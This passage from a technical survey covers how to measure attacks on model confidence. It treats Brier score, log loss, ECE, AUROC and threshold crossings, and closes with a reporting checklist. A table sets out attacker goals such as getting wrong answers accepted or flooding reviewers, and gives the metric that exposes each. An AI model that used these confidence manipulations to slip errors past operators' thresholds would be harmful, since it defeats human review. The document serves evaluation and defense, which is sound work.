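Even without an attacker, a model can have a low ECE and still give poor probabilities. *RCProb* (2026) compares ways of turning large collections of decision trees into readable rules. The simplified model with the lowest ECE had an average confidence (0.723) close to its accuracy (0.717), but its Brier scores and log loss were much worse than its rivals'. *RCProb* concludes that researchers should report calibration error and proper scores together.

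A proper score can also show what kind of damage an attack did. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) gives the standard split into calibration and refinement. For the Brier score, with a(b) as the accuracy and p(b) as the confidence in group b, these are

calibration part = sum over groups of (n(b)/n) × (a(b) − p(b))²

refinement part = sum over groups of (n(b)/n) × a(b) × (1 − a(b))

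Before the attack, the calibration part is 0 and the refinement part is 0.145. The overconfidence attack raises the calibration part to 0.030 and the underconfidence attack raises it to 0.090, and neither affects refinement. The swap raises the calibration part to 0.082 but improves refinement to 0.133, because every answer at 0.65 is now right and the confidences therefore carry slightly more information. A defender who discovered the swap could use that information to recalibrate the model and end up with a better one than before the attack, until the attacker changed tactics.

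Log loss depends heavily on wrong answers given with near-certainty. If an attack raises the model's confidence in one wrong answer out of 100 from 0.9 to 0.999999, log loss rises by 0.115 and the Brier score by only 0.002. Log loss therefore suits systems in which near-certainty has special consequences, but one answer can dominate the result.

### The dispute over proper scoring rules

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue for Brier score and log loss because these metrics measure forecast quality across many thresholds. In their review of papers from three conferences, they found that most researchers instead used one fixed threshold or looked only at the top-ranked cases.

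Their argument rests on a link between proper scores and decisions. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs t and sending a right answer to review costs 1 − t. The best policy for a calibrated model is then to accept answers whose confidence is at least t. A proper score is a weighted average of these costs over all values of t:

score = integral from 0 to 1 of w(t) × cost(t) dt

The Brier score gives every threshold t the same weight, w(t) = 2. Log loss uses w(t) = 1/[t(1 − t)], so a threshold of 0.99 gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5.

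*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) objects that a model can get a low score through high accuracy despite poor calibration, and that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. The first objection is much weaker here, because an answer-preserving attack holds accuracy fixed, so any change in these scores comes from the confidences. The second still applies, since in the example the Brier score ranks the underconfidence attack as worst, while log loss ranks the swap as worst.

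Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, call a score decision-aligned if it always ranks forecasts by their expected usefulness over some weighting of possible decisions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fails this test for yes-or-no decisions. The effect of one answer's confidence on ECE depends on the other answers in its bin, even though those answers have no bearing on the decision about that one. For instance, raising the confidence of a wrong answer in an underconfident bin can lower ECE, which counts as an improvement, but it always worsens the Brier score for that answer.

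The Brier score and log loss pass, but Schneider and colleagues call their weightings pathological. The Brier score gives equal weight to every trade-off between the two kinds of error, as if nothing were known about the decision. Log loss puts most of its weight on extreme trade-offs, where one kind of error hardly matters.

The example supports this criticism. The operator's threshold of 0.8 implies a loss of 0.8 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.2 for reviewing a right one. The total loss for the 100 answers is 10 without an attack, 16 under either the overconfidence or the underconfidence attack, and 24 under the swap. The Brier score ranks the underconfidence attack as more harmful than the swap because 58% of the increase in the score under the underconfidence attack comes from thresholds below 0.65, which this operator does not use.

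To average over more relevant thresholds, Flores and colleagues propose limiting the Brier score to a chosen range, and Schneider and colleagues propose letting the user choose the weights. With equal weight on thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, the average costs in the example are again 10, 16, 16 and 24. This kind of average seems the best single number for an operator who knows roughly what mistakes cost. A researcher who attacks a public benchmark has no operator to ask, so the ordinary Brier score is a reasonable default.

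### Ranking and thresholds

Here, AUROC (the AUC-ROC described earlier) is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Before the attack, the right answer has higher confidence in 756 pairs and 688 are ties, so AUROC is (756 + 344)/1,600 = 0.69. After the swap, the right answer never has higher confidence and 800 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.25. A value below 0.5 means a user would do better trusting the less confident answers.

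AUROC, like AURC, depends only on the order of the confidences. AURC also depends on how many answers are wrong, so AUROC is easier to compare between models with different accuracies. A strong overconfidence attack can lower AUROC by creating ties. If the attack raises every confidence so high that the system rounds it to 1.00, AUROC falls to 0.5 even though the attack moved no wrong answer above a right one.

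The protection an unchanged order gives depends on how the operator sets the threshold. Galil and El-Yaniv note that users often choose a threshold to accept a desired share of answers. An operator who always takes the top 60% of answers would accept 6 errors with no attack, and the same 6 after either the overconfidence or the underconfidence attack. An operator with a fixed threshold of 0.8 would accept 20 errors after the overconfidence attack and none after the underconfidence attack. The swap produces 20 errors for both operators.

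For a fixed threshold, the most direct measure is the number of answers that cross it. The overconfidence attack moves 14 wrong and 26 right answers above 0.8. The underconfidence attack moves 54 right and 6 wrong answers below it. In the swap, 14 answers cross in each direction, which leaves the totals unchanged, so a tester has to check each answer for a crossing.

An attack can push many answers over a confidence threshold while hardly changing any other score. If an attacker raises the confidence of 14 wrong answers from 0.79 to 0.81, average confidence rises by 0.003 and the Brier score by less than 0.005, but a system with a threshold of 0.8 accepts 14 more errors. At a threshold of 0.9, the same attack would not change which answers the system accepts. A study should therefore use the threshold of a real system where one exists, or give results for several thresholds, as Lee and colleagues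 did for their heart-rhythm classifier.

An operator can measure the loss at one threshold without stored confidences. As *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* points out, the calculation needs only the true outcome and whether the confidence reached the threshold. A log of accepted and deferred cases contains the latter.

### Confidence under reworded prompts

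Recent work on language models also measures how much confidence changes when the prompt changes. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to the input as one of four sources of uncertainty and compares 21 ways of estimating uncertainty, using seven scores grouped into ranking, calibration and coverage. Its survey of earlier work shows that most methods that compare several sampled answers have been tested only on ranking, so their calibration under attack would be hard to compare with earlier results.

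Xia and colleagues turn the comparison of wordings described earlier into a score:

robustness = 1 − average over questions of the standard deviation of confidence across wordings

The robustness score can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Across models and methods, it was not closely related to the older scores. Brier score and ECE were much more closely related to each other, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1.

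This robustness score describes ordinary variation well but can understate an attack, because it averages over all wordings while an attacker picks the most damaging one. If nine wordings give a confidence of 0.9 and a tenth gives 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.09 and robustness is 0.91, but an attacker who uses the tenth wording lowers confidence by 0.30. A test of attacks should report the largest change for each question, with its sign.

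High robustness also doesn't show that a confidence score is useful, because a score that barely changes whatever the input is hard to attack. On a set of science questions, a method based on the model's attention patterns had an average robustness of 0.99 and an ECE of 0.02, but its AUROC was only 0.55, so its scores separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

### Matching the measure to the attacker's goal

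| Attacker's goal | Most direct measure | Measures that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Get wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers that move above the threshold, and the error rate among accepted answers | ECE can fall, and AUROC can stay the same |
| Flood reviewers | Right answers that drop below the threshold | AUROC can stay the same |
| Make confidence useless for choosing cases | AUROC, AURC or errors among the top-ranked cases | Average change and signed ECE can stay at 0 |
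| Delay one group of people | Right answers in that group that drop below the threshold | Any score for all cases together |
| Get the operator to withdraw the model | The calibration score that the operator monitors | Accepted errors can fall |

The error rate among accepted answers can distinguish attacks that lead to the same number of accepted errors. The overconfidence attack and the swap both lead to 20 accepted errors, but the overconfidence attack results in 100 accepted answers and the swap in 60, so the error rates are 20% and 33%.

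For operators who can act on only a fixed number of cases, such as a lender with money for 50 loans, the best measure is the number of errors among the cases they choose. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the seven common scores they examined, including accuracy, ECE, Brier score and log loss, reliably ranks models by how useful they are for this kind of selection.

### A minimum report

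Researchers often don't know who will use a model or what an attacker will want. Seven results would let readers judge an attack against most of the goals above:

1. the share of individual answers that changed, with right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes listed separately
2. the average change in confidence, with its sign, for right and for wrong answers
3. a calibration score before and after the attack, with its uncertainty
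4. a ranking score, such as AUROC or AURC
5. the number of right and wrong answers that crossed a stated threshold in each direction
6. the size of the perturbations the attack actually used, not just the budget
7. the performance of at least one detector, at a stated rate of false alarms

Each of the main studies leaves gaps. Obadinma and colleagues do not report a ranking score, so their results do not directly show how often wrong answers ended up with higher confidence than right ones. Galil and El-Yaniv did not test a detector, and Lee and colleagues do not report how many individual answers changed.

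To estimate the uncertainty in the third item, researchers should compare scores question by question, since the same questions appear before and after the attack. In the example, the overconfidence attack raises the Brier score by 0.030. The standard error of that change is 0.016 in a question-by-question comparison, but 0.041 if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. Independent samples would need more than six times as many labels to give the same precision. Even with question-by-question comparison, 100 labels are barely enough to distinguish this change from zero. Researchers should also allow for ECE's upward bias. When training varies, as in federated learning, they need several runs and should report the spread. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues with a temperature of 0.2 on CIFAR-100, signed ECE averaged −2.93% over five runs with a standard deviation of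 13.94 points, so some runs must have ended underconfident and others overconfident.

A fair test of stealth also needs a misclassification attack with perturbations of similar size, for the reasons given in the discussion of detectors. Reporting the same seven results for that attack would show how much harm each kind of attack does at a given risk of detection.
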